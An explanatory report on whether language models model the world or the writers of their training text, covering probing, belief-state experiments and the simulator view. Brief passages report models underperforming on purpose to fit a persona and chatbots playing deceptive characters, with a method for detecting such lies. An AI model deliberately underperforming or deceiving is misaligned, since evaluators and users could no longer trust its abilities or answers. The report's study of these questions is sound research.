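# Do language models model the world or the process that wrote their text?

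## What are the two things a language model might be modeling?

A language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which companies train on trillions of words of mostly human writing. Human writers describe the world, but they also misremember it, invent parts of it and lie about it. A program that predicts their text well could therefore have learned about two different things: the world the text is about, and the process that produced the text, which includes the writers, what they believed, what they wanted and what sort of document they were writing. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of these a language model represents. The question matters to users because it affects whether they learn from a model's answers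 what is true or what somebody would write.

A conspiracy theorist might write, "Birds are not real; the government replaced them all with robots." *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses a similar claim as an example. A language model asked to respond as a bird scientist will tend to give correct information about birds, but if asked to respond as a conspiracy theorist, it might answer that birds are robots. The sentence is false about birds but typical of its author. What would a program need to have learned to predict it?

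To predict the missing word, a program would mostly need to have learned about the author. If the earlier posts on a forum accuse the government of watching everyone, then "robots" is a good guess, and knowing more about birds wouldn't improve it. But suppose the post goes on to explain that the robots sit on power lines to recharge. Although the theory is false, birds do sit on power lines, and a program that hadn't learned this would predict the rest of the post less well. It would also do badly if it assumed that a believer wrote every such sentence, since a satirist, a novelist or a journalist quoting somebody could have written the same words and would go on differently.

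### From the world to the token

The route from a fact to a piece of training data runs roughly like this:

world → observer → author → document → token

Several steps separate a fact about the world from the text a language model is trained on. An observer sees part of the fact, or misreads it. An author, who may be the observer or may have heard the story third-hand, comes to believe something and has a reason to write. The author produces a document in some genre, and an editor may change it. Software then cuts the document into tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model works with. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-4's software cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Some documents skip a step. For example, a weather station can log temperatures with no author in the ordinary sense.

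The "world state" means the facts that a text is about, whether or not its author knows or reports them. The "text-generating process" means everything between those facts and the written token. Both consist largely of latent variables, quantities that nobody can read directly off the page but that help explain what is on it. If s stands for the world state, a for the whole text-generating process and w for the text, the chain amounts to the factorization

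P(s, a, w) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(w | a)

The last factor does not contain s, so someone who knew everything about the process could predict the text without knowing anything more about the facts. But a predictor must work out who is writing and what they believe from the earlier tokens alone. Observers often see roughly what is there, so the facts are also evidence of what the writer believes.

Researchers mostly agree on this general picture but place the hidden variable at different points in the chain. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024), it is what goes on in people's heads, which includes grammar and everyday physics but also stereotypes and misinformation that people treat as fact. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) calls its hidden variable a "world" but uses the word for a speaker's belief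 state. One such world is the perspective of the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók, and another is that of a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. The paper therefore separates the probability that a text occurs from the probability that it is true. In *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025), the hidden variable is the pooled sensory and bodily experience of a whole society, and in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), it is the environment itself, of which tokens are noisy observations. When a paper claims that language models recover "the world", it helps to check which of these the word refers to.

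The two targets also overlap, because authors are part of the world. If a newspaper article about conspiracy theorists describes a man who believes birds are robots, his belief is part of the world state, and the text-generating process is the journalist's. The question "does it model the world or the authors?" therefore has no good one-word answer. It is more useful to ask which variables a network represents (what birds are, what a writer thinks they are, or both) and which of them determines the next token when they favor different words.

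### Training

Most current language models learn by next-token prediction. The network starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, so its early predictions are no better than chance. At each step it receives some text from the training data and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After billions of these steps, the model can write fluently by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

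The cross-entropy loss measures the gap. For a single prediction, it is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus. Resnik explains why developers use this measure, treating a language as a probability distribution p over strings of words and a language model as a second distribution q that should approximate p. The natural measure of fit is then the relative entropy D(p‖q), which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Nobody knows p for a natural language, but the cross-entropy equals D(p‖q) plus a term that does not depend on the model, and it can be estimated from a large sample of text.

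Suppose that nine in ten writers on some forum complete "Birds are actually" with "robots", and the tenth writes "animals". A model that gives "robots" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.47 bits. A model that gives "animals" a probability of 0.99 because it is true has an average loss of about 6 bits. The formula for the loss has no term for truth, so truth affects the loss only to the extent that it affects what people write.

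A network with only this training is called a base model. Companies then turn it into an assistant through later stages called post-training. They may train it on examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they ask people to rank the model's answers, fit a second model to the rankings and use its scores as rewards. In a newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by running code the model wrote. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one account of how the stages fit together, in which the initial training teaches a distribution over personas (kinds of speaker with their own beliefs and traits) and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A base model and the assistant made from it could therefore differ in what governs their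 output, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### Carrying, encoding and using information

Discussions of what a model "represents" often mix three claims that need different evidence: that the training text carries information about something, that the network encodes that information, and that the network uses it.

Text carries a lot of information about the world, even when nobody set out to report it. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, recalls an old dispute about whether word counts reveal anything about grammar. "New York" is more frequent in English text than "Dayton, Ohio", but this difference reflects the two cities' populations fairly well and has nothing to do with grammar. Such counts don't indicate what kind of fact they reflect. Resnik gives the example of "nurse",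 which appears near "hospital" because of what nurses are, and near "she" because of how a particular society distributes jobs. Both regularities are in the data, and in Resnik's view a network that learns only from such regularities has no basis for telling the two kinds apart.

A network encodes information in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while it processes a text. To test what they encode, researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a translation model. Researchers can run many English and French sentences through the model, collect the activations at one layer, and train a probe to tell from the activations alone which language each sentence was in. If the probe's error settles at a low value, the activations carry information about the language.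 In Yetman's terms, the mutual information I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) is above zero, which means that knowing the feature z reduces the uncertainty H about the activations R, and vice versa.

A probe's success means little unless the probe is simple. A powerful probe could work out the answer itself from information that the rest of the network never combines. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, you probably can too, but a clever friend's success doesn't show that you can. If a simple probe fails, that proves less, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for it to detect.

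Even an accurate probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Their probe still told past from present with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did about as well as on networks whose training sentences had varied in tense. Much of this information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since probe accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 percent when the starting vectors were random. These were small networks of older designs, but the point does not depend on size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) likewise says of current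 systems that an accurate probe is evidence of a correlation, but not evidence that the model relies on what the probe found.

To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the activations that seem to encode it and check whether the output changes in a way that fits the feature. Yetman describes an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activation in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even identified itself as the bridge. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because networks often have a second pathway to the same output.

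Under Yetman's definition, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so supports behavior that holds up when circumstances vary, and the state helps cause that behavior. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it represents only the streets, because its owner uses it only to navigate.

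Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes similar criteria, which Yetman restates, and adds that a representation must be able, at least in principle, to get its object wrong. Yetman drops this condition, arguing that a map with errors everywhere except the highways still works perfectly well for a highway driver. But the condition is useful for distinguishing representations of facts from representations of authors, because we have to settle what a state is about before we can call it mistaken. Activations that register "birds are robots" are wrong about birds but can be right about what the conspiracy theorist believes.

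A network's output alone is therefore weak evidence of what it encodes. A network could encode both that birds are animals and that this writer thinks they are robots, and use only the second when it predicts the next word of the post. Its false continuation would not then be evidence that it lacks the fact. A true continuation is only weak evidence that it has the fact, since most people who write about birds know that they are animals, and a model of those people would produce the same word.

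### Three answers

One answer is that a language model models only text. Borchmann (2025) defends this view in *Language Models Model Language*, using the linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as the totality of what people say and write. Borchmann argues that training pushes the model's predictions toward the frequencies of tokens in the corpus, so the model is "a direct model of textual corpus", and complaints that it has no contact with physical reality are irrelevant. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant holds the related view that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that the model's makers construct.

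This seems accurate as a description of the training objective, but it may not describe what a network has to compute to meet that objective. Millière and Buckner call inferring the second from the first the "Redescription Fallacy". A piano, for example, is a set of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony. Resnik grants that a model could match the distribution of human text without reproducing the process behind it, but he would be shocked if models as good as the current ones had captured nothing important about that process.

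Yetman reports an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that makes the disagreement more concrete. They gave a language model sixty examples that paired color names with the numerical codes for those colors, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among the model's top three guesses 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when they shuffled the pairs at random. When they rotated the whole color space, so that every pair was wrong but the relations between colors stayed the same, the score was 36 percent. Memorized pairs cannot easily explain that score. But the model did equally well with labels that were false of the actual colors, so it was relying on the structure of the color space. Borchmann, who thinks meaning is mostly a matter of relations between words, could accept this result fairly easily.

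A second answer is that the model represents only the people who wrote its text. This answer builds on the premise in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that each web document comes from a particular person with a mental state and a goal. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has denied that imitating people amounts to modeling the world at all.

The remaining answer is that the model represents the world, including the people who write about it. Milička, who builds on the view of language models as simulators, writes that a perfect predictor would simulate every process behind a text: the physical world, fictional worlds, and the minds of the writer and the intended reader. Milička concedes that current models are far from this ideal, but thinks they are good enough to simulate many of those processes. The result would be a model of the world as people have experienced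 and recorded it, with the gaps in that record. *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, which treats language as a "sensor" for the world, argues that what a model learns from text should be stronger on causes, relations and abstractions, and weaker on exact quantities and on how things look, sound and feel.

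## Why would predicting text call for a model of its authors?

The text a language model learns from seldom comes with a record of what its authors believed or why they were writing. The argument that a good predictor has to work these things out anyway begins with how people produce a corpus. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, makes this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*, using the philosopher Michael Bratman's belief-desire-intention model. An agent in this model has beliefs B about the state of the world (for instance, a probability for each possible state) and desires D (a ranking of the states that might come about). Out of these it forms intentions I, some of which are intentions to tell other people something. Andreas then treats the writing of a corpus as sampling in three steps:

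1. (B, D) ~ p_agent(·, ·). A writer with certain beliefs and desires turns up from the population.
2. I ~ p_intention(· | B, D). The writer forms an intention to communicate that fits those beliefs and desires.
3. U ~ p_utterance(· | I). The writer puts the intention into words, the utterance U.

The training data contains only the utterances, U. Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of the distribution p(U), which results from averaging over all the other variables. The state of the world affects the text only indirectly, through what people believe. Andreas calls the scheme a simplification, since moods also shape what people write, some text has no particular purpose, and programs produce some of it.

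A corpus produced this way constantly contradicts itself, but a single document is mostly consistent because one person wrote it with one set of beliefs. To show the consequences, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, another third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. He trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the one behind today's chatbots) on 10,000 articles without labeling the authors.

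Of the articles the trained network generated, 31 percent fitted an A-type author, 33 percent a B-type, and 36 percent only an author who believes everything. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time. Whether a proposition was true had no effect on the training articles, so the network could learn about their authors from them but not about the world.

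Andreas concludes that the context constrains the beliefs, desires and intentions of a "hypothetical author". Suppose a model has generated "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to sample "sentient". Hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, but to continue plausibly the model has to predict what else someone who does would believe. This author need not exist, and nothing committed the model to rutabaga sentience before it sampled the word.

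Some evidence for this comes from real text. Andreas recounts an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. The value of a single neuron predicted whether a film review was positive with 92 percent accuracy, and when they held it at an extreme value, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment. The inference sometimes fails, however. A GPT-3 model continued the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by explaining that she always made it for the narrator as a child, a combination that no author with coherent beliefs would write.

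### Weighing the candidates

A few words rarely settle who wrote them, so an ideal predictor has to average over the candidates. *In-context learning and Occam's razor*, a 2024 paper, gives the standard formula, in which z stands for any latent variable behind the text:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ_z P(next token | text so far, z) · P(z | text so far)

The first factor is the prediction we would make if we knew z. The second is the probability of z given the text so far, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to P(z) · P(text so far | z). The formula follows from the laws of probability for any choice of z, so it doesn't show that a network computes the sum.

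Suppose a corpus consists of weather diaries. It rains on 30 percent of days. Careful authors, who are 80 percent of the total, report the weather correctly 95 percent of the time. The other 20 percent are careless and always write "dry". A predictor sees only the notes. (Being careful is a lasting trait here. If z also included what the author was about to write today, the weather would drop out of the sum, since it affects the text only through the author.)

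The chance that the first note reads "rain" is

0.8 × (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.256

A predictor that answered 0.3 would be right about the weather and wrong about the text. Now suppose the note reads "dry". There are four combinations of weather and author, and Bayes' rule changes their weights as follows:

| Weather | Author | Weight before any note | Weight after one "dry" | Chance that this author's next note reads "rain" |
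|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | careful | 0.24 | 0.016 | 0.95 |
| rain | careless | 0.06 | 0.081 | 0 |
| dry | careful | 0.56 | 0.715 | 0.05 |
| dry | careless | 0.14 | 0.188 | 0 |

The chance of rain is now 0.016 + 0.081 = 0.097. But if the same author writes a second, independent note that day, the chance that it reads "rain" is 0.016 × 0.95 + 0.715 × 0.05 = 0.051, about half as high. It is lower because, if it did rain, the author is probably one of the careless ones, who never write "rain".

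The predictor has to track the weather and the author jointly. If it treated the probabilities of rain (0.097) and a careful author (0.731) as independent, it would give a second note a 0.100 chance of reading "rain", nearly twice the correct value. The prediction also depends on who writes the next note and which day it describes. If a different author writes about the same day, the chance of "rain" is 0.110. If the same author writes about the next day, and the weather on each day is independent, it is 0.234.

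The two questions can come apart almost completely. After fifty notes reading "dry" from one author on one day, the author is very probably careless, so the notes are poor evidence and the chance of rain has climbed back to about 0.25. The chance that the next note reads "rain" is below 0.01. And if every author is careless, the notes are the same in all weathers, and the predictor needs no weather variable at all. (If every author is careful, it needs no author variable.)

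For two notes, a program needs no variables that stand for weather or authors. It could count how often "rain" follows "dry" in the diaries and get 0.051 from the table of counts. But fifty notes can form more than 10¹⁵ different strings, and no corpus would contain enough of each to count, so a program would have to treat some strings as equivalent.

### Which distinctions a predictor needs

Which strings can it safely treat as equivalent? Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, has a general answer. It puts two pasts in the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

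past₁ ~ past₂ if and only if P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂)

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) show in *Computational Mechanics* that these states are the minimal representation consistent with accurate prediction. *What Is a Macrostate?* explains that they are the coarsest grouping of histories that keeps all the available information about what comes next, and that any other grouping that predicts equally well only subdivides these groups (apart from cases with probability zero).

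In the diaries, "rain, dry" and "dry, rain" belong to the same state, as does every other string with at least one "rain" and equal numbers of the two words. Any "rain" means the author must be careful, and equal numbers of the two reports cancel out. A predictor therefore doesn't need to distinguish between these strings. In general, it needs to represent only distinctions that change the distribution of future text. It can leave out facts and authors' private beliefs that never affect what anyone writes.

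The future here means all later text, not just the next token. Two detective stories may both continue with "the" even though the butler is guilty in only one. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model trained to predict one token at a time should still distinguish such stories. Their later differences will eventually appear in the next token, and a model that had stopped distinguishing the stories would then predict that token worse.

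This result shows which pasts an optimal predictor must tell apart, but not that it must use one variable for rain and another for carefulness. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same stream of tokens. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes minimal models of an environment, of an agent, and of the two together. The joint model has no outside input and describes the combined record of actions and observations. A model that learns from finished text seems closest to this joint case, since it cannot change the weather, keep the author the same, and see how the notes change.

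### Working out what kind of document this is

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without changes to its parameters. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". GPT-3's developers had not trained it to learn from examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explain the ability as a by-product of inferring what kind of document the prompt comes from.

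Training documents stay coherent over many sentences. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text, a model has to infer what Xie and colleagues call the document's latent concept, θ, and it makes the same inference from a prompt. The prediction is the earlier sum with θ in place of z. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is proportional to exp(n · r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, this relative weight shrinks exponentially with n.

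A prompt made of separate examples doesn't read like an ordinary document. Biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples is misleading evidence about the concept θ. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, if the evidence within each example outweighs the error from the joins. They assume that the right concept was among those behind the training data and that the model fits that data exactly.

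They tested this on about ten million tokens of synthetic text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When all the training text came from one concept, extra examples made no difference. In-context learning also failed when the training text had random transitions or when the prompt came from a concept absent from training.

θ is closer to a genre than to a fact, so in this report's terms it is part of the text-generating process. A model that recognizes a biography can predict that a nationality comes next, but to predict "Polish" it must also have learned Curie's nationality.

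Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, 2025) argue more generally that models must adapt to context when their training sequences come from a mixture of sources. Shai and colleagues suggest treating the people represented in the training data as such sources. A model would then have to infer the person and the state of that person's text, much as the diary predictor has to infer the author and the day.

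### Belief states inside networks

Shai and colleagues looked for such inferences in the activations of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They generated the training text with hidden Markov models, simple machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. The belief state η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states given the tokens so far. ("Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about minds.) When a token x arrives, the optimal update is

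η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to one. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, whose corners stand for certainty. For one such machine, Mess3, the points that the update rule can reach form a fractal.

The transformer had no access to the hidden states. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from its final-layer activations, 64 numbers for each token, to the belief states, and the mapped points formed the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

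Mess3 can't show that the network represents more than its next prediction, because each of its belief states gives a different next-token distribution. A second machine emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations still closely followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine activations from all the layers to find this geometry for the second machine. They did not test whether the network uses what they found, and both machines were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains how attention,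 which moves information between tokens in a transformer, could build the geometry.

A network that tracked both a world and an author could keep them in one joint representation or two separate ones. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied the general version of this choice by combining five hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. A joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate ones would together vary in only 10. It took 11 dimensions to account for 95 percent of the variation in their trained transformer's activations.

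They then replaced some tokens at random, so that beliefs about the five processes became correlated and separate representations lost information. The networks still started with about ten dimensions and, where there was enough noise, expanded only later in training. Separate records also lose information in the weather diaries, as the gap between 0.100 and 0.051 shows. It is a guess that the same bias holds in large models, but if it does, they might keep separate records of the facts and the author even though this would make their predictions slightly worse.

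In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) come closer to the case of authors by training transformers on the combined output of simple programs that react to each other. They found that the transformers represented each program separately. When they replaced the belief state for one program with one from a different history, the predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to what the new state implied, though this did not work for every process they tried. When they left one program's outputs out of the text, an ideal predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because its beliefs about the two programs had become entangled. The trained networks also used more dimensions. Ordinary text resembles this harder case, since it shows what authors wrote but usually not what they saw. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process can be described as agents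 reacting to each other, so finding agent-like parts in a network wouldn't prove that agents produced its training text.

All of these networks were small, and researchers had trained them on the processes they then looked for. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six openly available language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V, generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these for the study, so the training data is unlikely to have contained them. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then leveled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of process, the probes did better than next-token probabilities alone could explain. Inserting a different belief state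 into the activations shifted the predictions toward what it implied, while inserting a random one did not.

These models seem to make both inferences, first about which process is running and then about its current state. The result also goes beyond the toy models of Xie and colleagues, which failed on unfamiliar concepts, perhaps because their training data contained only five concepts, far fewer than a web corpus does. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that their models could predict well, and they leave open whether the extra information in the belief states affects predictions further ahead.

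There is much less evidence from ordinary prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that in the earlier experiments the hidden process dictates the entire language, so success there doesn't carry over to real text. It proposes having a language model write ordinary prose while a known hidden process nudges its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, then testing whether a model tracks the belief state for that process. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches the activations of pretrained models for the triangles and higher-dimensional equivalents that belief states would form. It presents its two best candidates as preliminary and leaves open whether such shapes exist for variables like the mode of discourse. It would be even harder to test whether a model tracks an author's honesty, because for most documents nobody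 can calculate the belief state that a probe should find.

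## What does the simulator view say is being simulated?

In September 2022, a pseudonymous researcher known as janus argued in an essay called *Simulators* that base models such as GPT-3 were a new type of AI, the simulator. Before large language models, researchers who thought about advanced AI had sorted it into a few types. An agent pursues a goal, an oracle answers questions, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does one particular job. janus argued that GPT-3 fit none of these. It could write the part of a character with a goal, but it would write the part of that character's enemy just as readily. Given a question, it might answer, or it might add five more questions as if it were continuing an exam paper.

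### Rules and characters

The argument starts from the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match those of the text. janus calls this target the simulation objective and defines it as ideal Bayesian prediction under the distribution the training text came from. During training, the model's predictions never become part of the text it reads next, so training doesn't reward it for steering a document toward something easier to predict.

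A predictor becomes a simulator when someone uses it to generate text one token at a time. janus compares the network to the laws of physics, with the text as the state of a small world and the network as the law that determines how that state changes. The laws of physics govern people who have ambitions and who pass or fail exams, but the ambitions and exam results belong to the people, not to physics. janus likewise calls the network the simulator and whatever appears in its text a simulacrum (plural simulacra), and treats goals as properties of the simulacra. A good enough predictor could simulate characters with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the limit of its own power. janus calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

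As janus acknowledges, the comparison with physics has a weak point. The complete state of a physical system fixes the probabilities of what happens next, but a page of text leaves out nearly everything that led its author to the next word. The analogy doesn't establish what the network infers about what the text leaves out.

The simulator view explains why asking for a clever answer can help. janus quotes a user who told the model to simulate a super-smart version of itself and got the correct answer at once. The text after a bare question could come from many kinds of writer, some of whom don't know the answer. Suppose that 40 percent of them would get it right, compared with 90 percent of writers introduced as brilliant. A good predictor would then give the right answer more than twice as often after such an introduction, even though the introduction adds no information about the subject.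 In the formula for averaging over latent variables, the added words change P(z | text so far).

A failed test may therefore reveal more about the character than about the network. Milička argues that saying "large language models cannot" do something only ever means that nobody has found an entity based on the model that can do it. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička and colleagues describe models that perform worse than they can in order to fit a persona.

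A prompt cannot elicit an ability that the network lacks. janus suggested that a predictor could outperform everyone in its training data, and cited the Decision Transformer, a network that learns control tasks by predicting recorded attempts. According to janus, it had excelled after training on random attempts. A researcher who had run such tests replied in a comment on the essay that with random data the network reached only 4 percent of the performance it reached with expert data.

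### What "simulate" could mean

In the discussion under the essay, readers used "simulate" in at least three ways. Most defenders meant only that the network applies learned regularities of text. On this reading, the text is the whole state of the simulation, and the network contains no person or planet. This claim is hard to deny but nearly uninformative. As one critic noted, any random process has a step-by-step rule if its whole history counts as its state. A table of word counts would then be a simulator too. The claim becomes informative only if we know which parts of the history the network keeps track of, which the belief-state experiments tried to measure.

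Others had models of authors in mind. One reader suggested predicting a base model's output by working out which real process most likely wrote the text so far, and then predicting what that process would write next. The reader meant this as a rule of thumb. As a claim about the network, it would mean that the network itself runs a model of the author.

On the most ambitious reading, the network runs a model of the world in which authors write. janus invites this reading by arguing that the most a predictor could learn from its data is the structure of the universe the data implies. Evan Hubinger and colleagues similarly compare training data to the output of cameras pointed at the world. Milička, more cautious, thinks language models model the world of narratives first and the physical world only derivatively.

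*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes a prompt for which these readings predict different outputs. The prompt asks for reviews of nonexistent films by characters known for telling the truth. If the network simulated the truthful character, the character should admit to never having heard of the film. Instead, the language model wrote the reviews. Regularities of text easily explain this, since a heading that announces a review is usually followed by one. But a model of the world would also predict a review. An honest critic couldn't have reviewed a nonexistent film, so someone else must have invented the film and used the character as its reviewer, and that person would go on to write the review. The result is therefore evidence against the network simulating the named character, though it could still be simulating whoever made up the page.

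Suppose we add a line explaining that a journalist invented the title to catch critics who bluff. A network with a model of the world should then have the honest critic confess, while one that had learned only what follows review headings should continue the review. But the second network could also produce a confession if its rules about text covered traps for critics, so we would have to look inside the network to tell which kind it was.

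Part of the confusion is that "simulates" is incomplete until somebody specifies what is being simulated and for whom. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, builds this into a definition. An observer O has a causal model M_O of some system, such as a coin, and a translation τ_O from the outputs of a language model L to states of that system. The language model simulates the system for that observer if

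M_O(Pr_O) = τ_O(M_L(Pr_L))

The left side is the distribution of outcomes under the observer's model, which for a fair coin is half heads and half tails. The right side is the distribution of the language model's outputs after translation. An approximate simulation only needs the two sides to be close. A language model that gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 meets this condition if a program samples from its probabilities. But if the program always picks the most likely token, it will write "Heads" every time, and the simulation fails even though the network is the same.

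By the same definition, an ideal predictor of the weather diaries would simulate the diarists well and the weather less well.

### Many characters at once

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used janus's terms to describe chatbots without treating them as people. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, but more like an improv performer than an actor with a script. It maintains a "superposition" of characters rather than settling on one in advance. This superposition is a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows it.

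Their example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. A human player would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, it names an object that fits, but if the user has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. (It could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden note.)

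When a model predicts a transcript of two people playing the game, its distribution expresses uncertainty about an object that one player already has in mind. When the model generates the answers itself, the same distribution describes a choice that nobody has made. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents the candidate characters internally, so their term "superposition" describes what the chatbot might write.

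They also use role play to separate three kinds of false statement. A chatbot can simply make something up, play an honest character but have the wrong information in its weights, or play a deceptive character. As an example of the second kind, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might name France as the champion, as an honest and well-informed person in 2018 would have done.

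Shanahan and colleagues propose telling these cases apart by generating the answer many times. Invented answers should vary widely in meaning, while honest mistakes should stay much the same. A deceptive character's answers might also be consistent, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows. The paper's example is a dishonest car dealer facing one buyer who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer would lie to each about whatever that buyer didn't know, so someone who played both buyers could catch the dealer lying. But if a character told everyone the same lie, the lie would look like an honest mistake.

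The paper is about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after reinforcement learning. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* likewise contrasts base models, which drift between voices and personalities, with current assistants, which are more stable. The persona selection model extends the simulator view to assistants by treating post-training as selecting one character.

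### Objections and replies

In *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes doubts that the frame adds much to the statement that a model predicts the next token of its training data. Barnes thinks it is more useful to ask exactly what that data contains than to picture an accurate simulation of the world. Another critic complained that it explains little to say GPT-4 wrote something because it was simulating someone who would write it.

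Defenders reply that people who knew GPT-3 predicted text still treated it as a single agent with its own opinions. The simulator frame reminds them that many different agents produced the training data, so the model's behavior should change when the context suggests a different agent. This seems right, but it makes the frame more a useful reminder than a theory. "It predicts text" isn't a full explanation either. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that this description confuses levels, since at the level where a language model predicts tokens, a person predicts sensory data.

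Another objection is that a prediction loss doesn't guarantee a faithful simulator. Different rules can fit the training text equally well but give different predictions for unfamiliar prompts. janus also raises this problem, and claims that GPT is a simulator only to the extent that it has taken on its training objective. One sympathetic reader preferred to say that GPT "currently produces simulations", which leaves open how it will behave later.

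Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, adds in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* that a system can be very good at prediction and very bad at generating plausible text. A chess game that a reader of *Simulators* generated with GPT-3 suggests one way this could happen. Given the opening moves, the model continued legally for about ten more. Black's thirteenth move then puts the queen on a square still occupied by Black's own bishop, and White replies by capturing a piece on the square the queen has just left. A model generating a game has to continue from its own mistakes, because they aren't replaced by the real moves as they are when it predicts a recorded game.

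*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also offers newer evidence of systematic bias. It had six models play characters from 40 books and scripts, starting partway through each story. It compared the results with the original continuations and, at 3,846 decision points, with what the same model did without the persona. The characters stayed recognizable and the models followed their personas, but the stories all became flatter and cooler and left their tensions unresolved. This shared drift is hard to explain if the models merely simulate whichever character they are given. But it could come from post-training, in which case it would tell us little about base models.

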